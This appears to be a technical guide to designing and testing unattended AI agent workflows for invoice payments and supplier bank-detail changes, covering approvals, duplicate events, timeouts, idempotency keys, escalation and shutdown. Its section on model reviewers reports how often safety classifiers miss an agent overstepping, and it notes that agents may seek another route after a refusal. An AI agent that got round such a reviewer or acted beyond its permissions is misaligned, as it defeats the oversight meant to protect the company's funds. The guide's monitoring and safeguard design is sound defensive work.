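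None of these studies measured a finance employee who receives a few requests a day by email, with her own name on the decision and $18,400 at stake. She has more reason to read carefully than a paid tester, and the company may have trained her to phone suppliers. But she hasn't seen the agent's run, the request may be one of 20, and nearly all the earlier ones were fine. The studies don't support a specific error rate for her, but they are good reason not to assume that human approval catches nearly everything.

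### How accurately models review

Model reviewers did better in some of the same tests. Anthropic's classifier, a model that examines each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands that the testers saw. It did worse on less obvious ones. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites earlier Anthropic figures in which the system missed 17% of real cases of an agent overstepping and wrongly blocked 0.4% of normal actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test in which the classifier missed 81% of risky actions in deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

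OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can send requests to a second model for review. OpenAI reports that in a sample of its employees' work, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that needed permission, so it seldom blocked them. The approval rate does not measure how the reviewer handles dangerous requests, which are so rare in real use that OpenAI had to test them with artificial cases.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for an AI approval stage. It gave models the same operation, such as a refund, with valid permission in some versions and without it in others, so a reviewer can't score well just by distrusting refunds. Two of eight systems judged all 160 written cases correctly, while another allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. On 1,215 further requests based on formal access rules, the best model made one wrong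 approval and ten wrong refusals. Requiring a second reviewer to agree removed the wrong approval but blocked 171 valid requests. For the supplier mailbox, a second AI stage could therefore leave many invoices unpaid for a small gain in safety.

Jing and colleagues also found that some apparent refusals were malfunctions. When they asked for a detailed, structured answer, the smaller of two models returned unusable output for 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, and their test system treated unusable output as a block. Copilot Studio instead passes a failed analysis to the next stage, so in a badly arranged flow the same malfunction could be taken as approval. Makers should count failures separately from rejections when testing.

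Model reviewers for programming agents also rely on the user. Anthropic's system returns to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. When OpenAI's reviewer refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way or stops to ask the user. The Friday run has no user, and the company does not want the agent to look for another way to change the bank details. On an enterprise platform, a refusal should end the run and leave the case for an employee.

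### Moving a trigger to autonomous mode

After approving the agent's actions for some weeks without a problem, the company will want to let it act alone. Microsoft suggests two to four weeks of observation for its Azure SRE Agent, but how much a clean record proves depends on the number of runs, not weeks.

If the agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate reasonably consistent with a clean record, roughly 3/*n*. After 100 runs without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Four weeks at 20 requests a working day produce 400 runs and a limit of about 0.75%, which still allows three errors in the next 400. If only 40 of the requests concern bank details, the limit for those is about 7%. To show that errors are rarer than one in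 500, the company would need about 1,500 clean runs.

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every error. If she catches only 45% of bad requests, as the volunteers did with short descriptions in the study by Hossain and colleagues, 100 approvals in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 6.6%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If so, the triggers that people always approve, which Microsoft suggests switching, may include those that people have stopped reading.

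The company can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by mixing harmless test requests, with a wrong account number or amount, in with real ones. If she rejects 20 out of 20, she probably catches at least 86% of errors like those. The company can similarly test the agent with invented fraud emails, which is the only practical way to see many frauds in a few weeks. Neither test covers a trick that nobody in the company has thought of, and fraudsters choose their methods after seeing what works.

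A company can use the cost of an error to set the number of clean runs it requires. It divides the cost of one undetected error by the expected loss per run it will tolerate, then multiplies by 3. If it tolerates $2 per run, a wrong acknowledgment that costs $20 of staff time to correct requires 30 clean runs. A mistaken payment to the account on file, which the real supplier will usually return at a cost of perhaps $100, requires 150. At 17 such invoices a day, 150 runs take nine working days, so Microsoft's two weeks would be about right.

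The company should make this decision separately for each tool and restart the count whenever anyone changes the instructions, the tools or the model. The amount, matching and hourly rules stay on after the switch, and a single serious error puts the tool back into review. The tool that changes bank details would need 27,600 clean runs, given a loss of $18,400 and the same $2. At ten requests a week, that would take about 53 years, so this tool stays supervised.

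## Errors, repeated events and handing a case to a person

A reviewer checks only one moment in the run. The trigger may fire twice for one email, or the payment system may be down when the accountant approves on Monday. In a chat, a clerk would probably notice a duplicate request or a missing payment. Nobody is watching the Friday run, so the workflow around the agent has to detect these faults and pass them to an employee.

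### What a success or error message proves

Where Copilot Studio doesn't support asynchronous responses, "flow completed" may mean only that the flow has started. According to Microsoft, makers can also remove the flow's reply action so that the agent responds as soon as it has triggered the flow. In either case, the agent has no basis for telling the supplier that the company has paid.

The accountant's "Approve" authorizes a payment attempt, which can still fail if the system account that makes the payment has lost a permission or the supplier's bank rejects the account number. The flow should look up the payment in the finance system afterward and base its message to the supplier on what it finds.

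A program that calls a workflow can also receive an error when the workflow has succeeded. Microsoft built Power Automate on Azure Logic Apps, its service for running workflows. According to Microsoft's *Receive and respond to inbound HTTPS calls to workflows*, if a Logic Apps workflow has reply steps but its branches skip all of them, the caller receives a "502 Bad Gateway" error, even when the workflow finished successfully. A builder could cause this by adding a branch for small invoices and forgetting to put a reply step in it. The workflow would pay the invoice, and the caller would conclude that the workflow had failed.

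| What comes back | What it establishes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Flow completed" or "202 Accepted" | The flow started | Whether it has finished, and how |
| A job number or event ID | Another system accepted the request | Whether that system carried it out |
| "Approve" | The reviewer allowed the action | Whether the action succeeded |
| "504 Gateway Timeout" or FlowActionTimedOut | No reply arrived in time | Whether the action happened anyway |
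| "502 Bad Gateway" | No usable reply arrived | Whether the action happened anyway |

### A timed-out flow may still pay

Microsoft doesn't say whether a flow stops after its agent receives FlowActionTimedOut, the error for exceeding the 100-second limit. Reports from related products suggest that it keeps running. *Long-running flow interaction with PowerApp*, a forum post, describes an app that called a flow that sometimes took 12 minutes. An error appeared at the flow's reply step with a message that the caller had timed out, so the flow must still have been running at that point. In *How to avoid action response time out*, a Logic Apps user got the same error at a reply step after a step that created a file, so the caller presumably received an error even though the file existed.

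Neither caller was an agent, so this evidence is indirect, but a maker should plan for the flow to keep running after the agent gets an error. If the approval and the payment come before the reply, the agent gets its error at about 16:42 on Friday, while the flow is still waiting for the accountant. She approves on Monday, the flow pays, and the reply step then fails because the agent has stopped waiting. The run history shows a failed run even though the supplier has been paid, and an employee who then pays the invoice by hand pays it twice.

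The agent can also cause a duplicate payment. Salesforce warns that a model may call the same action again after an ambiguous response, and a timeout is ambiguous. A second call on Friday would send the accountant a second request. If she approved both, the company would pay the $18,400 invoice twice.

For a 504 error, Microsoft tells makers to retry and to check whether the other system finished the work despite the timeout. For a 408 error, also a timeout, it recommends retries but mentions no such check. Repeating a lookup does no harm, but if a payment step is set to retry three times, and every attempt succeeds while its reply gets lost, the supplier is paid four times, for a total of $73,600. The maker should turn off automatic retries for the payment step and have the flow look for an existing payment before it tries again.

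### Events that arrive twice

Event delivery systems typically guarantee that each event is delivered at least once, according to Salesforce. Losing an event is usually worse than repeating one, so the sender resends any event it can't confirm arrived, and the receiver has to handle the duplicates.

Repeats also have more ordinary causes. According to a Microsoft support article, a flow can start several times when someone creates or edits a row in a SharePoint list because its trigger reacts to both creation and modification. The article recommends a trigger that reacts only to modification, which wouldn't suit a company whose list gets a new row for each supplier email. In the forum thread *Power automate run on created or modified running multiple times*, a user changed a document twice within a minute, and two approval flows started because the field meant to block the second hadn't changed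 yet.

A trigger can also fire without a new event. *Logic apps trigger state reset to 0001-01-01 causing a flood of triggers* (Katiyar, 2026) describes a workflow that checked another system every five minutes and emailed people about new items. The trigger lost its record of what it had already processed, and the workflow sent a flood of emails until the team disabled it. An invoice agent with the same fault might process old supplier emails again.

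Duplicates can appear even after the trigger has worked properly. On a Power Automate forum, Stefan reported that one approval action sent the same person several requests, and another user counted at least five for each approval. Xv described users who approved a request from an email and later opened a second copy and approved that too, so the steps after the approval ran twice. For the supplier's invoice, those steps would include the payment.

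Employees can also repeat a run. Microsoft's *Cancel or resubmit flow runs in bulk* explains how to resubmit up to 20 earlier runs at a time. Someone who finds 20 failed runs may resubmit them all, including any that made a payment before failing. Since January 2025, Power Automate has by default prevented users from resubmitting runs started by an instant trigger, such as a button, according to Microsoft's *New admin tenant setting for resubmitting Power Automate flow runs* (2025). A flow that starts from an incoming email has an automated trigger, so this default probably doesn't apply to it.

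### A key for each action

The remedy is to make the action idempotent, which means that it has the same effect whether the flow carries it out once or several times. The flow gives each intended action a key and refuses to act on the same key twice. It checks the key before it sends the approval request and again before the action runs:

```
key = event_id + "|" + action + "|" + target

# before sending the approval request
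if not insert_if_new(key, status="requested"): stop
send_approval_request(key)

# after the answer, before the action
next = "running" if answer == "Approve" else "closed"
if not change_status(key, from="requested", to=next): stop
if next == "closed": stop

result = run(action, target, key)
if result is confirmed: set_status(key, "done")
else: set_status(key, "unknown"); open_case(key)
```

The functions `insert_if_new` and `change_status` must each check and write in a single step. If a flow looks for the key and then writes it, two runs can both look before either writes, which is roughly what happened with the two quick edits in the forum thread. A database can prevent this if the builder declares the key column unique, because the second insert then fails.

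Suppose the supplier's email has the ID M-7741 and the invoice number is INV-2093. The key for the payment is `M-7741|pay|INV-2093`. The change of bank details needs its own key, such as `M-7741|change-bank|S-58`, because the reviewer decides on it separately. The payment then goes like this:

1. At 16:40 on Friday the email starts a run. The flow stores the key and sends the accountant a request.
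2. At 16:42 the mailbox delivers the same event again. The insert fails and the second run stops, so she has one request.
3. On Monday at 9:10 she approves. The status changes from "requested" to "running", and the flow sends the payment order with the key attached.
4. At 9:12 the payment system still hasn't replied. The flow marks the key "unknown" and opens a case for an employee, who looks for the payment before doing anything else.
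5. At 9:15 she opens a second copy of the approval email and clicks "Approve" again. The status is no longer "requested", so nothing happens.

The timeout branch should use the same conditional change, from "requested" to "expired". An approval that arrives later then can't start the payment.

The payment system also has to recognize the key. Salesforce says that a retry after an ambiguous response must reuse the original call's key. In its example, a refund action returns the existing transaction number if an agent calls it twice for the same order. That prevents double refunds, but a customer may be entitled to a second, partial refund on the same order. The action would then return the old transaction number, and the agent would report a refund that never happened. Including the event ID in the key avoids this, because the second refund comes from a different event.

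But if a supplier sends the invoice again on Saturday, the second email has a new event ID and so produces a new key. Only the finance system can show that INV-2093 is already paid or has a payment under way, so the flow has to check there too. The flow should also take the invoice number from the finance system's record, because if the agent wrote "INV-2093" in one run and "2093" in the next, the two keys wouldn't match.

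The event ID has to identify the email, not the delivery. A run ID changes each time the trigger fires, so a key built from it would never catch a repeat. The company should also keep keys for as long as a trigger might bring back old events. If it deleted them after 30 days, a reset trigger that replayed older emails could cause the agent to repeat its actions.

Keys can also block work that should go ahead. If the flow stores the key and then crashes before it sends the request, every later delivery stops at the first check, and the accountant never receives the approval request. A scheduled flow should therefore look for keys that have had the status "requested" for more than a few minutes without an approval ID.

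Microsoft (2025) describes another duplicate check, which it says can be adapted for Power Automate. The workflow passes the item's identifier to a second workflow, which counts the runs with that identifier within a time window and returns an error if there is more than one. This needs no table of keys, but the count seems to include the current run. Two runs that start together could therefore each get a count of two and both stop, leaving the invoice unprocessed. The check also counts earlier runs that failed before doing anything, so it might block a legitimate retry.

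### When the record changed but the payment failed

On Monday the accountant approves both the new bank details and the payment. The flow updates the supplier's record, but the payment system then rejects the order. The bank details have changed without the payment going through, which nobody intended.

The standard remedy is compensation, an action that cancels or corrects a step that has already succeeded. Salesforce's guide recommends that the agent roll back or flag the partial result before reporting the failure. It also recommends designing compensating actions as named actions alongside the normal ones, so that the agent doesn't have to improvise them.

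Rolling back would be a mistake here. The accountant phoned the supplier and confirmed the new account, so the number in the record is right even though the payment failed. If the flow restored the old number, the next payment would go to an account that the supplier may have closed. It is better to leave the record alone, mark the invoice unpaid, and open a case about the payment.

Restoring the old account number makes sense if the record changed without a valid approval, for example because the agent had a tool it shouldn't have had. The restoring action should read the old number from a copy that the flow saved before the change, and act only if the record still contains the number that this run wrote. Otherwise it could overwrite a clerk's later correction. The agent shouldn't supply the account number, because an action that writes whatever number the agent provides would give it another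 way to change bank details.

Some steps have no real compensation. The company can send a supplier a second email to correct the first, but it can't take the first one back. The flow should therefore send the reply last, after it has confirmed the payment.

Salesforce also advises against actions that do two things, such as creating a billing account and emailing a confirmation. If the email failed, repeating the action could create a second account. A flow can safely contain both the record change and the payment if each step has its own key, because a repeated run then skips any step that already succeeded.

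### Fault paths

In Salesforce Flow, a fault path is the branch a workflow takes when a step fails. Salesforce recommends adding one to every call to an outside system, because an uncaught error can end the agent's session. It also recommends one for the step that starts the agent. If Salesforce can't create the session, perhaps because too many are open, the fault path should create a case so that the event isn't silently lost.

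In a Copilot Studio agent flow, the maker builds the same thing with the "Configure run after" setting, which also handles expired approvals. The maker adds a branch after the payment step and ticks "has failed" and "has timed out". If the step failed, the payment probably didn't happen, but if it timed out, the payment may have gone through, so the branch has to check for it first.

ServiceNow's flows have an error handler, a separate set of steps that runs when the flow hits an error. A "failure" status from a step that runs an agent may not trigger it, because the step itself may have finished normally. A condition that checks the status catches the failure whether or not the error handler runs.

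Salesforce builders face a similar problem because an Agentforce agent that can't recover from a failed tool responds with an apology or explanation in ordinary language. As with an unanswered confirmation, the call itself succeeded, so a fault path on the step that called the agent presumably never runs. Salesforce tells the calling system to look for an error field in the response. But if the agent doesn't detect that its tool failed, it won't report an error, so the flow still has to check the payment itself.

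If an event makes the agent fail every time, retrying it only uses up sessions that other events need. Salesforce recommends setting a maximum number of attempts, after which the event goes to a queue for human review with its full context.

### Handing the case to an employee

On Agentforce, escalation usually means transferring a conversation to a person. Salesforce's *Create a Sample Outbound Flow for Agentforce Service Agents* describes a flow that passes a conversation from the AI agent to a service representative through Omni-Channel, Salesforce's system for routing work to employees. Salesforce's *Support Agentforce Service Agents* describes the same transfer for messaging channels. According to UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors*, supervisors can also transfer a conversation by hand. They see a live list of active messaging conversations and can click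 "Transfer to Rep", which removes the AI agent and starts the outbound flow.

The Friday run has no conversation for a representative to join. It probably wouldn't appear in the supervisors' list either, because that list covered only messaging when Salesforce announced it.

Escalation can also fail in a chat. A presenter in a Salesforce training session explained that the conversation then goes back to the agent, which has to follow its escalation instructions for its next reply. The platform blocks further escalation in that session, so the customer can't use it to reach a representative who becomes free five minutes later. The invoice agent's handover shouldn't depend on somebody being free at that moment.

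For runs without a user, Salesforce's guide suggests creating a case, raising an alert, or sending the event to a dead-letter queue, which stores events that a system couldn't process for someone to deal with later. In its example of an abandoned shopping cart, the agent also creates a follow-up task for the employee responsible for the customer.

Copilot Studio has a built-in topic called Escalate, but a topic is a piece of conversation, so it only works when a user is present. For event-triggered agents, Microsoft gives the example of an agent that checks new database rows for duplicate accounts and creates a To Do task when it finds one. Because such an agent uses the maker's credentials, the task may end up on the maker's personal list, whereas an accounts team needs a shared list or a queue.

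On ServiceNow, the flow can assign the supplier's record to an accounts group and add a note on what the agent did. If the agent is still waiting for its supervisor, the group should cancel that run first.

On any platform, the case should contain the original email, the event ID, the status of each key, the phone number on file, and a list of the steps that have already succeeded. A clerk who reads only "Payment failed" may change the account number back or pay again. The case also needs an owner and a deadline, because the run stays stalled if nobody reads the queue.

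Opening the case when the email arrives is better than waiting until something goes wrong, because a run that has crashed or is stuck waiting for an answer can't report the problem itself. If the flow that receives the email creates the case and only a confirmed result closes it, every stalled or failed run leaves an open case. If 18 of a day's 20 requests were completed, the accounts team would find two open cases that evening, even if no alert had gone out.

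### Who finds out about a failure

Copilot Studio's Activity page helps only if somebody opens it. When an agent runs into an error, it sends a message with an error code. Microsoft expects the user to give that code to an administrator, but the Friday run has no user to do this.

An agent that has used up its message capacity gives a message that it has reached its usage limit. It should start working again within five minutes after an administrator adds capacity. If the capacity runs out on Friday evening, the company may not find out until a supplier complains. The company should also go through the emails that arrived in the meantime by hand, because it can't assume that the agent will pick them up.

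The failure emails that Collab365 describes go to the flow's builder, whose credentials an event-triggered agent often uses. If the builder leaves and IT closes the account, the connections may stop working and the warnings may go to a mailbox nobody reads. The fault path should therefore alert a shared mailbox or an on-call employee.

ServiceNow's message about a failed run reaches only someone who has its panel or chatbot open. Salesforce says that if an event-triggered agent fails partway through a run, the company can find out only from logs, dashboards and alert thresholds, because no caller is waiting for an answer. It recommends recording the ID of the triggering event throughout the session, so that an employee can trace a wrong payment, for example, back to the email that started it.

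All of these records exist only if a run started. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot common issues with triggers* describes triggers that failed to register with the outside service, sometimes because the company's network blocks Power Automate's addresses. The flow then doesn't start until somebody fixes the problem, changes the flow and saves it again. The history therefore contains no failed runs, and an error dashboard shows zero.

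A daily test email can reveal that the agent has stopped processing messages. The company sends a harmless message to the supplier mailbox every morning, and a separate scheduled flow alerts an employee if no case for it appears within half an hour. The alert has to come from outside the agent's own flow, since that flow may have stopped.

### Switching the agent off

When an agent starts paying the same invoices repeatedly, the company needs to stop new runs first. In Copilot Studio, the trigger is a flow that the maker can open in Power Automate and turn off, which stops new events from reaching the agent. An administrator can also block event triggers for a whole environment, though this affects agents that work properly too. In ServiceNow, an administrator can deactivate the trigger and leave the agent available to employees who start it themselves. On Salesforce, turning off the flow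 that calls the agent is cleaner than deactivating the agent, because the flow would presumably produce an error for every email if it kept calling an inactive agent.

Runs already under way have to be canceled separately. Microsoft offers a "Cancel all flow runs" option for runs in the "Waiting" or "Running" state, and suggests turning the flow off if more unwanted runs might start. Canceling a run doesn't undo changes it has already made. If a run changed a supplier's account number before somebody canceled it, the new number stays, so an employee should check every key with the status "running" or "unknown".

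Pending approval requests can outlast the flow. In *Loop and thousands of still running executions*, o365_comunity asked what would happen to thousands of waiting runs that a loop had started by mistake. A member of the support team answered that deleting the flow wouldn't affect active approvals, and that the flow's owner had to turn it off and then cancel the approvals. In a design with two flows, the second flow also has to be off, or an accountant who works through old requests will start payments that the company meant to stop.

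For the invoice agent, the order would be as follows:

1. Turn off the trigger, and the second flow if there is one.
2. Cancel the waiting and running runs, and check that the list shows them as canceled.
3. Cancel the open approval requests, and tell the reviewers to ignore any emails they still have.
4. Mark the keys of canceled requests "closed", so that a late answer has no effect.
5. Look through the finance system for scheduled payments and changed account numbers from the affected period.

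The accounts team should also arrange to handle new emails by hand while the agent is off. Depending on the trigger, emails that arrived during that time may all start runs when somebody turns the agent on again, and some of those invoices will already have been paid. The check for paid invoices has to be working before anybody restarts the agent.

### A test in which nobody answers

Most of the vendors' gaps described so far concern what happens when no person responds, and a company can fill many of them by testing the whole workflow over one weekend. Like the overnight test of a confirmation prompt, this test uses a separate environment, real email and a harmless supplier record. The triggers, accounts and settings should match the real ones, and the payment system must be unable to send money.

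On Friday at 16:40, a tester emails new bank details and an $18,400 invoice to the mailbox. The reviewers have been told not to respond. The colleagues who should receive alerts shouldn't know about the test, because they would look for the alert. At 17:00 the tester resubmits the run to imitate a repeated event. Everyone then leaves the run alone until the last timeout and escalation have passed, which may take a week.

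| What to look at | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| Supplier's record | The old account number |
| Payments | None to the new account, and at most one to the old account |
| Messages to the supplier | None that says the company has accepted the change |
| Approval requests | One for each action and reviewer, despite the resubmitted run |
| The agent's run | A final status, or a visible sign that it is waiting |
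| Cases | One, with an owner, the email and the steps taken |
| Alerts | One that reached an employee, with the time it took |

The tester then has the accountant approve the expired request. The approval should change nothing, and she should be able to see that it came too late. This step often matters more than waiting for the request to expire, because a late approval is the one answer a maker is unlikely to have tried.

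A second round tests faults that occur after an approval. The tester removes the payment account's rights, sends a new email, and lets the accountant approve both the change and the payment. The record should contain the new number, the invoice should be unpaid, and a case should explain both. In a third round, the tester turns the trigger off while a request is pending and checks whether approving the request still has any effect.

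If a step has no visible result after a week, the company should count the test as failed, even if no money moved. It should repeat the test when it changes the agent's tools or when the vendor moves its environment to new infrastructure, since either can change what happens to an unanswered request.
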